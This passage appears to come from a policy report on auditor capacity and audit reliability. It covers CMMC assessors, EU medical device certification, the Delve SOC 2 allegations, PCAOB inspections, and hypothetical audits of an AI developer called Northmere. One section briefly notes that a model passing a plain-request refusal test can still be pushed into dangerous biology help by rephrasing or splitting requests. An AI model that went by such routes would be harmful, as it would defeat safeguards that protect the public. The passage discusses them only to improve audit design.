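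The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. The number of assessors had grown by about 470 in eight months, and at that pace it would reach roughly 2,700 by the end of 2028. That would be enough if each assessment takes no more than about 4.7 assessor-weeks. The forecast is therefore plausible for short assessments but much too optimistic for 12-week ones.

More assessors would have done little to address the department's main complaint, the cost of compliance. According to GovConWire, the head of the Small Business Administration spoke of costs approaching $600,000, presumably for a single company. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, estimates that the assessment itself costs $30,000 to $50,000. Most of the money goes to securing computers and documenting the work, which contractors have to do whether or not anyone checks.

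A task force began reviewing the programme that week. Davies gave it 60 days, plus about 15 to compile its recommendations, and promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*. The department also asked companies seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy lists. They cover costs, paperwork and which security measures work, but not the supply of assessors.

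By September the department had over 1,100 responses, more than half of them in favour of the pause (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies wanted to move away from assessments that check a company at a single point in time. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

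### Idle assessors before a deadline

Many assessors probably had time to spare, even though officials worried about a shortage. The Cyber AB says about 2,000 contractors obtained Level 2 certificates between early 2025 and August 2026, or roughly 1,300 a year. Even if each assessment took 12 assessor-weeks, the 633 assessors there were in December 2025 could have completed about 2,400 a year. Failed assessments and part-time assessors would explain some of the difference, but if assessments usually take much less than 12 assessor-weeks, the spare capacity was larger.

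Many contractors weren't ready, and a contractor that expects to fail has no reason to book an assessor. Smith cites a report by CyberSheath, a company that sells help with CMMC, which found only 1% of the defence industry fully prepared in October 2025. While 69% claimed to comply based on their own assessments, only 30% had had a validated outside check.

Even a well-prepared contractor could save money by waiting. An early certificate would start to age before any contract required it, and the government might change the rules in the meantime. In July, waiting turned out to have been cheaper.

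Assessors can be idle now and still be too few later, because their unused time can't be saved. If 600 assessors could complete 9,200 audits a year but have only 1,300 to do, capacity for 7,900 audits goes unused, and the companies that could have been audited that year instead join the queue before the deadline. Meanwhile, assessment firms have no reason to hire because they see little demand.

The suspension may make the next shortage worse. About 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses, and they paid to secure their own computers and train staff before they could sell any assessments. They had already waited through a three-year pause while the department rewrote the rules. The Cyber AB warns that they would not survive another long pause unless assessments continue and existing certificates keep their value. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a firm that loses money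 on one government programme will probably be slower to invest in the next.

Most of the estimates come from organisations with a stake in the answer. CyberSheath gains if contractors think they are unprepared. PreVeil wants small companies to assess themselves with good documentation, which its software produces. The Cyber AB needs there to be a programme for which it can accredit firms, and the department needed to justify a suspension. GAO is the most disinterested source, but it counts people and firms and doesn't report how long an assessment takes. Assessment time makes a fourfold difference to capacity in the example, so a programme should publish it along with its count of assessors.

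### Europe's medical device certificates

The European Union had a similar shortage of assessors for medical devices. Its Medical Device Regulation, which began to apply in May 2021 after a year's delay, set stricter requirements for products such as pacemakers and surgical instruments. It also made notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to carry out legally required assessments, apply for designation again. The regulation therefore reduced the number of assessors while increasing their work.

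By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and getting a new one commonly took over a year, so hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe.

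In March 2023 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2023/607, which gave manufacturers of the highest-risk devices until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028. The reasons lawmakers gave in the text were that notified bodies lacked capacity and that many manufacturers, especially small ones, were not prepared. The same two problems later appeared together in CMMC.

The extension came with a condition that CMMC's suspension lacked. To keep selling under an old certificate, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024. This requirement gave notified bodies a reason to hire and showed regulators how much demand there was.

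Old medical devices had earlier certificates, and their makers remained under some supervision. But if a government postponed an audit requirement for an AI developer such as Northmere, there might be no earlier audit to rely on.

### The supply of AI evaluators

Auditing all of the most advanced AI models might seem easy because so few companies build them. Suppose the six signatories of the White House accord each release four major models a year, and each release needs 100 assessor-weeks of work, roughly the size of Apollo Research's planned stay at OpenAI. The 24 audits would take 2,400 assessor-weeks, or about 52 full-time assessors. Britain alone has hundreds of AI assurance companies.

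Few of those companies could audit Northmere, however. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understand. This may be too strict, since a building inspector need not lay bricks as well as a bricklayer. But a team without anyone who has trained a large model would struggle to notice what Northmere left out of its account of the training.

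Capacity then depends on the scarcest speciality. Suppose each audit needs ten weeks from a virologist who can judge a model's answers, and only three such virologists are available. They have 138 working weeks a year between them, enough for 13 audits. The other 11 releases would go without a proper check for dangerous biology, even if the programme had hundreds of spare software testers.

The problem is worse when releases coincide. If Northmere will wait only four weeks before a release, an audit of 100 assessor-weeks needs 25 people at once. The 52 auditors could handle two such releases in the same month, but a third developer would have to wait, accept a smaller team or release its model without an audit. Competing developers may well release models close together, so a programme with enough auditors for an average month could still have too few in a busy one. The accord itself creates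 a peak in demand by having all six companies hire an auditor by the end of December.

Developers also recruit from the same small group of people as auditors do. If Northmere hires five testers from its auditor, Tolland, the developer gains staff who know how outsiders look for faults, and Tolland has five fewer people to do that work. A takeover would have a larger effect. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, as it reportedly considered doing, other developers would have lost a possible assessor. METR already has work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its staff cannot freely move to whichever company most needs examining.

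CMMC at least has a reserve of potential assessors, since by August over 2,000 people held its junior certificate and could later qualify. AI auditing has no comparable group that an accreditation body could count, and many of its likely recruits could earn more at an AI developer.

### How a shortage lowers standards

The easiest response to a shortage of auditors is to shorten the audits. Suppose one in every 500 records at a careless company shows that someone copied sensitive files without approval. A team that checks 2,000 records in 12 assessor-weeks has a 98% chance of seeing at least one such record. In three assessor-weeks, the team might check only 500 records, which would reduce the chance to 63%.

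Short audits would still find more careless companies. If one company in ten has this fault, the 600 assessors would find about 580 a year with short audits and about 225 with long ones, because short audits would let them visit four times as many companies. But the short audits would also give nearly 340 careless companies a false pass, compared with about four for the long ones. A government that mainly wants to find careless contractors might reasonably choose short audits, but a hospital that relies on a single certificate for Northmere's model would be better served by a long one.

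Scheme owners can also make it easier to become an assessor. The Cyber AB wants to replace the government background investigation for CMMC assessors, which takes several months and delays new recruits, with a commercial check. It argues that assessors rarely see the sensitive information and that the government does not require this investigation for people who check lower-risk cloud services. The change seems sensible, since a background check doesn't show whether someone can find a fault. Making the same change would be riskier for AI auditors who might gain access to a model's weights.

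A shortage of auditors also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. If only three firms can audit Northmere, but one designed Northmere's controls and another hopes Northmere will buy it, a strict rule against conflicts leaves one firm. If that firm is busy, officials would have to choose between an audit with a conflict and no audit, and they could easily persuade themselves that disclosing the conflict was enough.

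A shortage also makes auditors harder to punish. Suspending one of CMMC's 110 assessment firms would remove about 1% of the programme's capacity, if the firms were equal in size. Only five outside organisations work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Suspending one of them could interrupt several audits and leave a developer without a replacement, and a firm that knows this has less reason to fear suspension.

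If none of these concessions is enough, the government may postpone the requirement. Companies that expect a postponement have another reason not to prepare.

### Ways to add capacity

Phased deadlines work best when they spread out the bookings as well as the legal duties. Under CMMC's three-year rollout, contractors could still put off assessment until a contract required it. A better schedule would give each company its own deadline, starting with the most dangerous systems, and require a signed booking well before it. The EU's conditional extension followed this principle. AI developers could give auditors several months' notice of planned releases, although they would want protection against leaks to competitors.

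Auditing by risk can save more time. Suppose only a quarter of the 80,000 contractors needed an outside audit every three years, about 6,700 a year, and the government had a random 4% of the remaining 60,000 audited each year. The total would be about 9,100 audits a year, just within the 9,200 that 600 assessors could complete if each audit took three assessor-weeks.

Such a system needs a good way to decide who is low-risk. PreVeil would let small and medium-sized businesses assess themselves, with real penalties for false statements, and keep outside audits for larger companies. But a small machine shop may hold the drawings for an important weapon, so a company's size doesn't reliably show how much harm a theft could do. Self-assessment also has a bad record among defence contractors. The department created CMMC after its inspector general found in 2019 that they did not consistently follow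 the security rules. The Cyber AB admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside ones that followed, partly because staff who report a fault to their managers may be reporting their own poor work. Random audits would give such staff a reason to be candid if the audits were frequent enough.

Auditors could also repeat less work. A contractor that makes a significant change to its network currently needs a complete new assessment, which discourages it from improving security. The Cyber AB proposes "delta" assessments that cover only what has changed. This would help with AI, where a developer may release several models a year without altering its data centre. Auditors could reuse much of their work on how Northmere protects its weights, but they would need to repeat the tests for dangerous behaviour, because further training can change a model's answers on subjects it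 wasn't meant to affect.

The Cyber AB has also proposed reducing the minimum team for simple cases from three certified assessors to two, a leader and a quality reviewer. This would save time only where the third assessor was unnecessary. If removing that assessor cut the work per audit from three assessor-weeks to two, 600 assessors could complete 13,800 audits instead of 9,200. If the leader had to take over the third assessor's work, capacity would not change.

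Public money would go much further in AI than in CMMC. At a hypothetical $500,000 a year each, including equipment, 52 AI auditors would cost $26 million, less than half of what METR recently raised in commitments over six months. A government could pay them through quiet months so they were available for the next release, and pay for trainees to work beside them. But it could not produce experienced auditors at short notice, and higher salaries would partly just move people from one evaluator to another. Funding should therefore start before the audits become compulsory.

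Automation could help sooner. The Cyber AB says the current CMMC rule mostly requires assessors to work by hand, while the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 allows AI tools within limits. Under such standards, a person must still make the final judgement and take responsibility for it. If eight of an audit's 12 assessor-weeks are spent collecting and sorting evidence, and software does three-quarters of that work, the audit takes six assessor-weeks and capacity doubles to 4,600 audits. If software did all eight weeks' work, capacity would rise to 6,900 at most, because interviews and judgement would still take four assessor-weeks.

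The software that auditors use to examine an AI system may itself be a model made by the company under examination or by one of its competitors. It could also have the same weaknesses as the model it is checking. Auditors could test the software by planting known faults in the evidence and counting how many it finds before they let it do a human auditor's work.

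## When a certificate tells the reader nothing

An audit is a rubber stamp if it is almost as likely to pass a subject that fails the criteria as one that meets them. A reader learns almost nothing from its certificates, though most of them may be correct. People often use the term for an auditor that passes nearly everyone, but the pass rate matters less to a reader than how far a pass depends on the facts.

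### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 1,000 companies apply for a security certificate and 700 of them meet the criteria. A customer who knows only this should be 70% confident that an applicant picked at random meets the criteria. The table compares a careful auditor with one who approves every applicant.

| | Careful auditor | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for compliant companies | 665 of 700 (95%) | 693 of 700 (99%) |
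| Passes for non-compliant companies | 60 of 300 (20%) | 294 of 300 (98%) |
| Total passes | 725 | 987 |
| Share of passes that went to compliant companies | 92% | 70% |

A certificate from the careful auditor should raise the customer's confidence to about 92%, because 665 of its 725 passes went to compliant companies. One from the rubber stamp leaves it at about 70%. The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

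odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if compliant ÷ chance of a pass if not)

The odds before the audit are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. A certificate from the careful auditor multiplies them by 95 ÷ 20, which gives about 11 to 1. A certificate from the rubber-stamp auditor multiplies them by 99 ÷ 98, which barely changes them.

The same calculation applies to Ames and Birk, the auditors in the earlier proficiency test. A pass from Ames multiplies the odds by 6 (60% ÷ 10%), while a pass from Birk multiplies them by only 2.5 (100% ÷ 40%).

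The confidence a pass justifies also depends on how many applicants comply. If only 200 of the 1,000 did, as could happen with a new AI standard that few developers meet, a pass from the careful auditor would mean a 54% chance of compliance. If 970 complied, 97% of the rubber-stamp auditor's passes would be correct. An auditor therefore cannot prove its worth with a long list of clients who never had a security breach.

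### Why a high pass rate proves little

An auditor that passes 94% of applicants may have well-prepared applicants. Companies hire consultants, hold practice audits and postpone the real audit until they expect to pass. If 98% of applicants are compliant by the time the careful auditor arrives, it will pass about 94% of all applicants.

Failures can also stay private. A company that fails an audit may fix the problem, return three months later and pass, so the public sees only the certificate. This is a good outcome because the audit made the company improve.

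A certificate is weaker evidence of compliance if companies can retry the audit without fixing anything. The careful auditor passes a non-compliant company 20% of the time, so a company that makes up to three independent attempts has a 49% chance of passing at least once. If every applicant may do this, a certificate should raise the customer's confidence that a company complies to only about 83%. Scheme owners should therefore record failed attempts, including those with other auditors.

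### Better signs of a rubber stamp

Evidence about an auditor works the same way as the evidence an auditor provides. A sign that an auditor skips the work is useful only if it is much more common among auditors who skip it than among those who don't.

Identical wording across reports may be innocent, because auditors reuse descriptions of their duties and methods. Repetition is more suspicious in the findings, which should differ from company to company. A repeated typing error shows that somebody copied the text, but the auditor may still have done the test it describes.

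A conclusion written before the evidence was collected is a stronger sign that the certificate tells the reader nothing, since an honest auditor cannot yet know the result. Some auditors might start from a draft in which every control passes and then correct it, so a reviewer would need to check whether they ever make corrections.

The easiest way to judge whether an audit was implausibly fast is by the hours of work. An auditor who spends six hours on 90 controls has four minutes for each. The number of days from start to report is less informative, because software can collect some evidence quickly. *Reviewer Alert* (2026), from the American accountants' professional body, AICPA, lists the hours spent on SOC 2 work as a risk factor for reviewers of accounting firms to consider.

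An auditor's record of finding no exceptions (controls that failed a test) becomes harder to believe as the number of audits grows. If a careful auditor would find an exception in just one audit in ten, it would have about a 0.5% chance of finding none in 50 audits.

Back-checks give the most direct evidence, as they did in Gujarat. Inspectors could also compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones. If 30 out of 100 companies fail inspection in each group, the certificate doesn't help the reader judge which companies are likely to fail, even if the audit reports look professional.

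### How a SOC 2 report is meant to work

Several of these signs appear in allegations that became public in March 2026 about Delve, a start-up that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports.

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accounting firm reports on the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data. Every examination covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often several months.

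The company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must then decide how to test each control, carry out the tests, record the results and write an overall opinion. If the company or its consultant writes the auditor's part, the reader still has only the company's word.

A SOC 2 report contains an opinion and detailed results for customers to read. It is not strictly a certification, as the Journal of Accountancy points out, but many customers treat it as one and check only that it exists.

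This gives companies a reason to buy the fastest and cheapest report available. In February 2026, accountants who perform these examinations warned that promises of quick, cheap reports were threatening the service's credibility, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. It promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days instead of months, and it raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million.

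In *Delve*, published on March 19, 2026, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes DeepDelver as the pseudonym of a former client. DeepDelver worked with people from other client companies.

The main evidence from DeepDelver's group came from a leak. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports. The group analysed 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, the information security standard. The same oddly phrased sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports.

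The 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and results. In every one, the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had occurred, and the sentence reporting this was missing the same word each time. According to the reports, none of the clients had significantly changed its key staff or lost a customer. If just 5% of companies changed a key person during the period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about one in 600,000. These findings almost certainly came from a template.

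Some of the files still had blanks for the client's signature, description and diagrams, but already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion. Others contained strings such as "sdf" where the company's name should have been, apparently because someone had typed test entries into the spreadsheet. DeepDelver concludes that a program generated the reports from that spreadsheet. One client had replaced the standard description with a detailed account of its own systems, yet its controls and results were the same as the other clients'.

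DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went through two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. Both firms allegedly operated from India, had little more than mailing addresses in the United States and signed whatever Delve wrote. Signing another company's conclusions would break the profession's independence rules in any country, though an Indian office is not itself evidence of a bad audit. When DeepDelver approached Gradient directly, a director reportedly offered SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits together for less than $2,000, a price that recalls Gujarat's suspiciously cheap pollution audits.

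According to the post, Delve gave the author's own company ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, a risk assessment with ten default risks, and a public web page that listed security measures before any work had been done. The author admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when customers received false answers based on them. This admission makes the account more believable because it embarrasses the author's side too, but it also gives the author a reason to put as much of the blame as possible on Delve.

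### Delve's denial

Delve denies the allegations. Soon after the leak, its chief executive, Kaushik, emailed clients that a document with links to draft audit reports had become public through human error. In the email, which DeepDelver reproduces, he also called the accusations false and assured clients that their reports were valid. In its answers since then, Delve has left some of the facts undisputed.

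| Allegation | Delve's answer | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The reports are nearly identical | They use standard industry templates | A comparison of the findings alone, leaving out standard descriptions |
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Independent auditors are responsible for final opinions | The auditors' dated working papers |
| Delve sent clients to firms that would sign anything | Clients can choose their auditor, and the firms in its network are widely used | The hours each firm worked and the problems it found |
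| Delve supplied false evidence | It supplied templates | Clients' records of whether the meetings and tests took place |

Inc. reports Delve's claim about templates, in which Delve accepts that the reports are similar. Templates could easily explain a shared description of the auditor's duties, but they don't explain well why the reports list no changes among key staff at 259 companies, unless the auditors later replaced that text with real findings.

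So it matters a lot whether the leaked files were unfinished. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for some clients, including the payments company Ziina, and found that the only difference was a digital signature. If the same is true for the other clients, nobody corrected the drafts. An auditor could in theory have run every test and found nothing to change, but it would still have signed the implausible statements about staff.

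Delve also wrote, "We have never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the main allegation that Delve wrote the conclusions and other firms signed them.

The leak is established, and Delve does not deny that the reports are similar but has offered an explanation. No one has established that the auditors skipped their tests, that Delve's managers knew of this, or that they meant to deceive anyone. In May, Chio (2026) stressed in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven. Chio runs a company that helps businesses assess their suppliers, so he had no commercial reason to play down the allegations.

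### What happened next

Investors and customers acted before the allegations were proven. By early April, Delve had left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. Kocalar announced that Delve and Y Combinator had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief explained why it had asked Delve to leave. Insight Partners, which led Delve's largest funding round, deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one.

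Three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, said they were moving to Delve's competitors. Delve offered clients free new audits and dropped some audit firms, and Kaushik admitted some shortcomings. These reactions are weak evidence of fraud, because investors and customers would want to distance themselves from a scandal even if they thought the accusations were exaggerated.

A lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI, names Delve as a defendant because Delve had certified another company in the case as compliant. The complaint refers to the whistleblower's account, so it adds little independent evidence.

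The accounting profession has focused on auditors. Starting June 1, the AICPA had its peer reviewers (accountants who check other firms' work) look more closely at SOC 2 examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The journal has also warned auditors that a deal with a software vendor threatens their independence if it limits their power to set the scope and timing of their work, obtain evidence or report faults.

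### Who could have noticed

If the allegations are true, the signing auditors failed first, because they were supposed to do the tests and could have refused to sign. The clients also knew whether their board meetings had taken place, but they wanted the reports, and complaining would have meant admitting that their own statements were false.

Some of the clients' customers noticed problems. DeepDelver's company lost several deals when strict buyers asked for its risk assessment or the results of a penetration test that it had paid for but never received. But these buyers protected only themselves, and the company could still show the same report to buyers who asked fewer questions.

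IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends similar checks. A company can pick five to ten controls at random and see whether there is current evidence for each. It can also ask how many clients its auditor takes on each year and whether the auditor designed its own tests.

A buyer who sees only one report has no reason to be suspicious of a quarter without security incidents. The pattern is visible only to someone who can compare hundreds of reports, and a simple text search will then find it. Peer reviewers were best placed to catch it, provided they collected many reports from the same firm instead of reading a few files closely. This would have taken them little effort, and an accreditation body for AI auditors could do the same.

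A text search would not catch a forger who varied the wording, but a back-check might. DeepDelver says some of the company's laptops lacked disk encryption, which an inspector could have discovered by checking a few of them.

### Fraud, narrow scope and weak criteria

Fraud can make a certificate uninformative, but so can an honest auditor who examines too little or applies criteria that a dangerous system can meet.

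Suppose accountants at Tolland, the audit firm, are also licensed to perform SOC 2 examinations and examine the systems where Northmere keeps its customers' records. They test every control properly and find no exceptions. The hospital group learns something useful about the safety of its patient records but almost nothing about whether Northmere's model would help someone make a virus.

In that case, the scope is too narrow for the hospital's question. Developers with good data security may be slightly more careful about viruses too, so suppose 90% of developers with safe models pass the audit and 88% of those with unsafe models do. If the hospital was 70% confident in the model beforehand, a pass should raise its confidence to about 70.5%. The same audit can therefore be informative about data security but almost uninformative about dangerous biology.

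A certificate can cover the right subject and still tell the reader nothing if its criteria are too weak. Northmere could widen the scope by adding a control that requires staff to test each new model for dangerous answers before release. But a company specifies its own controls in a SOC 2 examination, so this one might require only ten questions and a manager's signature. Tolland could confirm that staff asked all ten questions every time, and Northmere would pass even if the manager approved a model that gave dangerous answers to all of them.

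Chio argues that buyers should ask whether a supplier does what its SOC 2 report claims. That question would expose fraud, but Northmere could truthfully answer yes in both examples.

The three problems also need different remedies. Back-checks and penalties deter fraud, but punishing Tolland would not fix a narrow scope or weak criteria. Customers need a clear warning or a further audit if the scope is narrow, and someone has to rewrite the standard if its criteria are weak.

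The AICPA and a company called AIUC have tried to fill part of the gap. Desai describes how they combine a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The certification includes technical tests of the agents, which auditors repeat every quarter. If a company's agent can issue refunds or read private email, these tests address its customers' concerns much more directly than an examination of its data security does.

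Retesting also helps with outdated certificates, although a developer that updates its agent weekly would release about 13 versions between tests. How much readers learn from a pass still depends on how many unsafe agents would fail. The scheme's owners could measure this by secretly submitting agents with planted faults and publishing the share that passed. Even a demanding test of agents might not cover Northmere's virus problem, because a model can give dangerous advice without taking any action.

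### An accurate certificate that misleads

Suppose Tolland tests Northmere's model by sending it 2,000 plain requests in English for help with dangerous viruses. The model refuses 1,986 (99.3%) and answers 14. The standard requires 99% refusals, so the model passes. Tolland issues a certificate headed "Independently Certified for Biological Safety" and describes the test accurately on page 9.

The certificate is very informative for someone who wants to know whether the model refuses at least 99% of such requests, because nearly every model that does would pass and nearly every other model would fail.

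The hospital group concludes from the heading that the model won't help anyone make a virus. But a person who wants a virus may rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or keep trying for a week. Suppose 30 of 100 models would withstand a week of attempts by a skilled person. Refusing plain requests is fairly easy, so all 30 strong models pass Tolland's test, but 66 of the 70 weak ones pass too. A pass should therefore raise the hospital's confidence that the model is strong from 30% to only about 31%.

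Tolland's certificate therefore tells readers nothing about the question they care about, even though the report contains no false statements and the testing no mistakes. Tolland could point to page 9 in its defence, but that defence would be weak if it chose the heading because Northmere wanted something impressive for its website.

### What the report should disclose

Desai thinks readers need to know who performed an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, what they examined and what they left out. She also wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and explain their methods. A useful report for Northmere's certificate would need further details.

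| Disclosure | What the hospital group could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and test dates | Whether it uses the model that Tolland tested |
| The criteria and who wrote them | That a model could give up to 20 dangerous answers and still pass |
| Exclusions and refused access | That nobody made a sustained attempt to get around the safeguards |
| Results, including every exception | How serious the 14 answers were |
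| Earlier failed attempts | Whether Northmere kept trying until it passed |
| Hours worked and who wrote each part | Whether Tolland had time to do the work and reached its own conclusions |
| Tolland's pass rate and back-check results | How often its passes have been wrong |

To avoid helping attackers, Tolland could publish the number and general type of dangerous answers and give the full text only to Northmere and a regulator. It should still disclose what it left out of its tests, since attackers would learn little from "We did not test for persistent misuse" that they couldn't find out by trying.

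The main limits should appear beside the word "pass", because many customers will never read page 9. An accurate heading would be "Refused 99% of plain requests in English; persistent misuse not tested". Tolland's contract could require Northmere to quote the whole heading whenever it advertises the result.

Before issuing the certificate, Tolland could also show it to a dozen hospital buyers and ask what they think it means. If most of them believe that nobody could use the model to make a virus, Tolland should rewrite the heading, even if every word of it is true.

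These disclosures would do much less against fraud. An auditor willing to invent test results could also invent the hours, so someone outside Tolland must be able to compare its report with its time records and test files.

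## Who disciplines a bad auditor

Tolland's accreditation shows that the firm could carry out a proper audit when the accreditation body last assessed it, not that it did so at Northmere. A regime therefore needs one power to decide who may audit and a separate power to find and punish poor work afterwards.

Entry rules alone lose their effect over time. An admitted firm that skips tests can charge less than its careful competitors until they skip tests too, and all of them still hold the qualifications that got them admitted. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from competitors who don't.

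*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence on audits from many industries. In some studies, car owners who could choose their own inspector picked lenient ones and dropped emissions stations that failed their cars. Several others found that changing accountants' licensing rules made no meaningful difference to quality. Inspecting finished work was more effective, and in one study it improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. In another, auditors whom the US regulator could inspect did better work than those it could not, although the comparison is imperfect because the uninspected auditors mostly had foreign clients.

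### When leniency pays

Suppose Northmere pays Tolland $500,000 a year. After a lenient report Tolland has a 90% chance of keeping the contract, and after a strict one 60%. Leniency is therefore worth 30% of $500,000, or $150,000 in expected income. A firm that cares only about money will be strict only if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from leniency

With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $150,000 ÷ 0.05 = $3 million, six times the annual fee.

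| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2% | $7.5 million |
| 5% | $3 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million |
| 20% | $750,000 |
| 50% | $300,000 |

Detection here means that Tolland is actually penalized. If a regulator back-checks 20% of audits, notices half of the lenient ones it checks and acts on half of those, a lenient audit has only a 5% chance of being penalized. Doubling the back-checks to 40% would halve the necessary penalty to $1.5 million. Acting on every lenient audit the regulator notices would have the same effect and probably cost much less.

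A firm also can't lose more than it has. If Tolland is worth $1 million, a $3 million fine deters it no more than a $1 million one, so the chance of detection has to rise above 15% to deter it. Small firms do much of the work in AI evaluation, so frequent back-checks matter more in this field than large fines.

If Tolland is lenient with ten clients, it gains $1.5 million and has about a 40% chance of getting caught at least once, so a single penalty would have to exceed $3.7 million to deter it. A regulator that catches Tolland once should therefore open its other files and penalise each bad audit separately.

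The condition leaves out some reasons Tolland might stay honest even with a smaller penalty. Many auditors would refuse to sign a false report whatever it paid. Hospitals might stop trusting Tolland if they learned what it had done, though a reputation for leniency could attract developers. A hospital that relied on the report and was harmed might also sue, but a court might not let it recover money from an auditor it never hired. The condition also leaves out the labour Tolland saves by skipping tests. If that saves $100,000, the gain from leniency rises to $250,000 and the necessary penalty to $5 million.

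Penalties this large should be reserved for skipped or falsified work. Even careful auditors will sometimes miss a fault, and if every miss could bring a $3 million penalty, they may refuse to certify safe systems as a precaution or leave the business.

### Accountants reviewing accountants

One way to find poor work is to have auditors inspect each other. The AICPA's programme requires accounting firms to have their accounting and auditing work peer-reviewed every three years, according to the *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The programme covers the SOC 2 reports at issue in the Delve affair.

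Peer reviewers know the work and where people cut corners. But they come from the same profession, and a firm normally hires its own reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest that exists between an auditor and its client. Fewer firms may want to hire a reviewer that grades harshly.

Most accounting firms pass their reviews. VSCPA, the Virginia accountants' society, reported on 61 reviews of firms' quality systems in 2025, with 56 passes, four passes with deficiencies and one failure. In 55 reviews of selected pieces of work, it recorded 46 passes, six passes with deficiencies and three failures. Virginia's firms may be good, but the figures don't show how many poor firms passed.

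Someone also has to check the reviewers. The Missouri Society of CPAs' *2025 Annual Report on Peer Review Activities* (2026) puts the minimum share of reviews to be checked at 2%, which would be two or three a year for a programme of Virginia's size. The AICPA also runs enhanced oversight, in which a specialist re-examines a reviewer's conclusion about a particular audit. The Journal of Accountancy reports that this has improved the performance of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s. This is the AICPA's assessment of its own programme, but the method is sound because it produces a second opinion that can contradict the first.

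### Inspection by a public board

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to oversee the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. Each year it inspects the firms that audit at least 100 of these companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection.

Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures below come from two Thomson Reuters articles and cover the Big Four firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

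| Inspection year | Deficient Big Four audits |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Across all inspected firms, the deficiency rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. In 2025, rates among the Big Four ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG, while two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

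Inspectors choose most of their sample for its risk, so these percentages do not describe all audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, where three of 64 audits were deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a complete assessment of a firm.

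The sudden fall to 8% has raised doubts about the PCAOB. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in its legal office, set them out in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He would have expected a rate of 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued, and he puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at one in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in three years. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, but none for this one.

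Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become softer. Firms see a draft of their report and have 30 days to challenge its findings privately with the board. They can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, to review the remaining findings. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members since early 2025. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks the most likely reason is that the board or the SEC stepped in to change findings.

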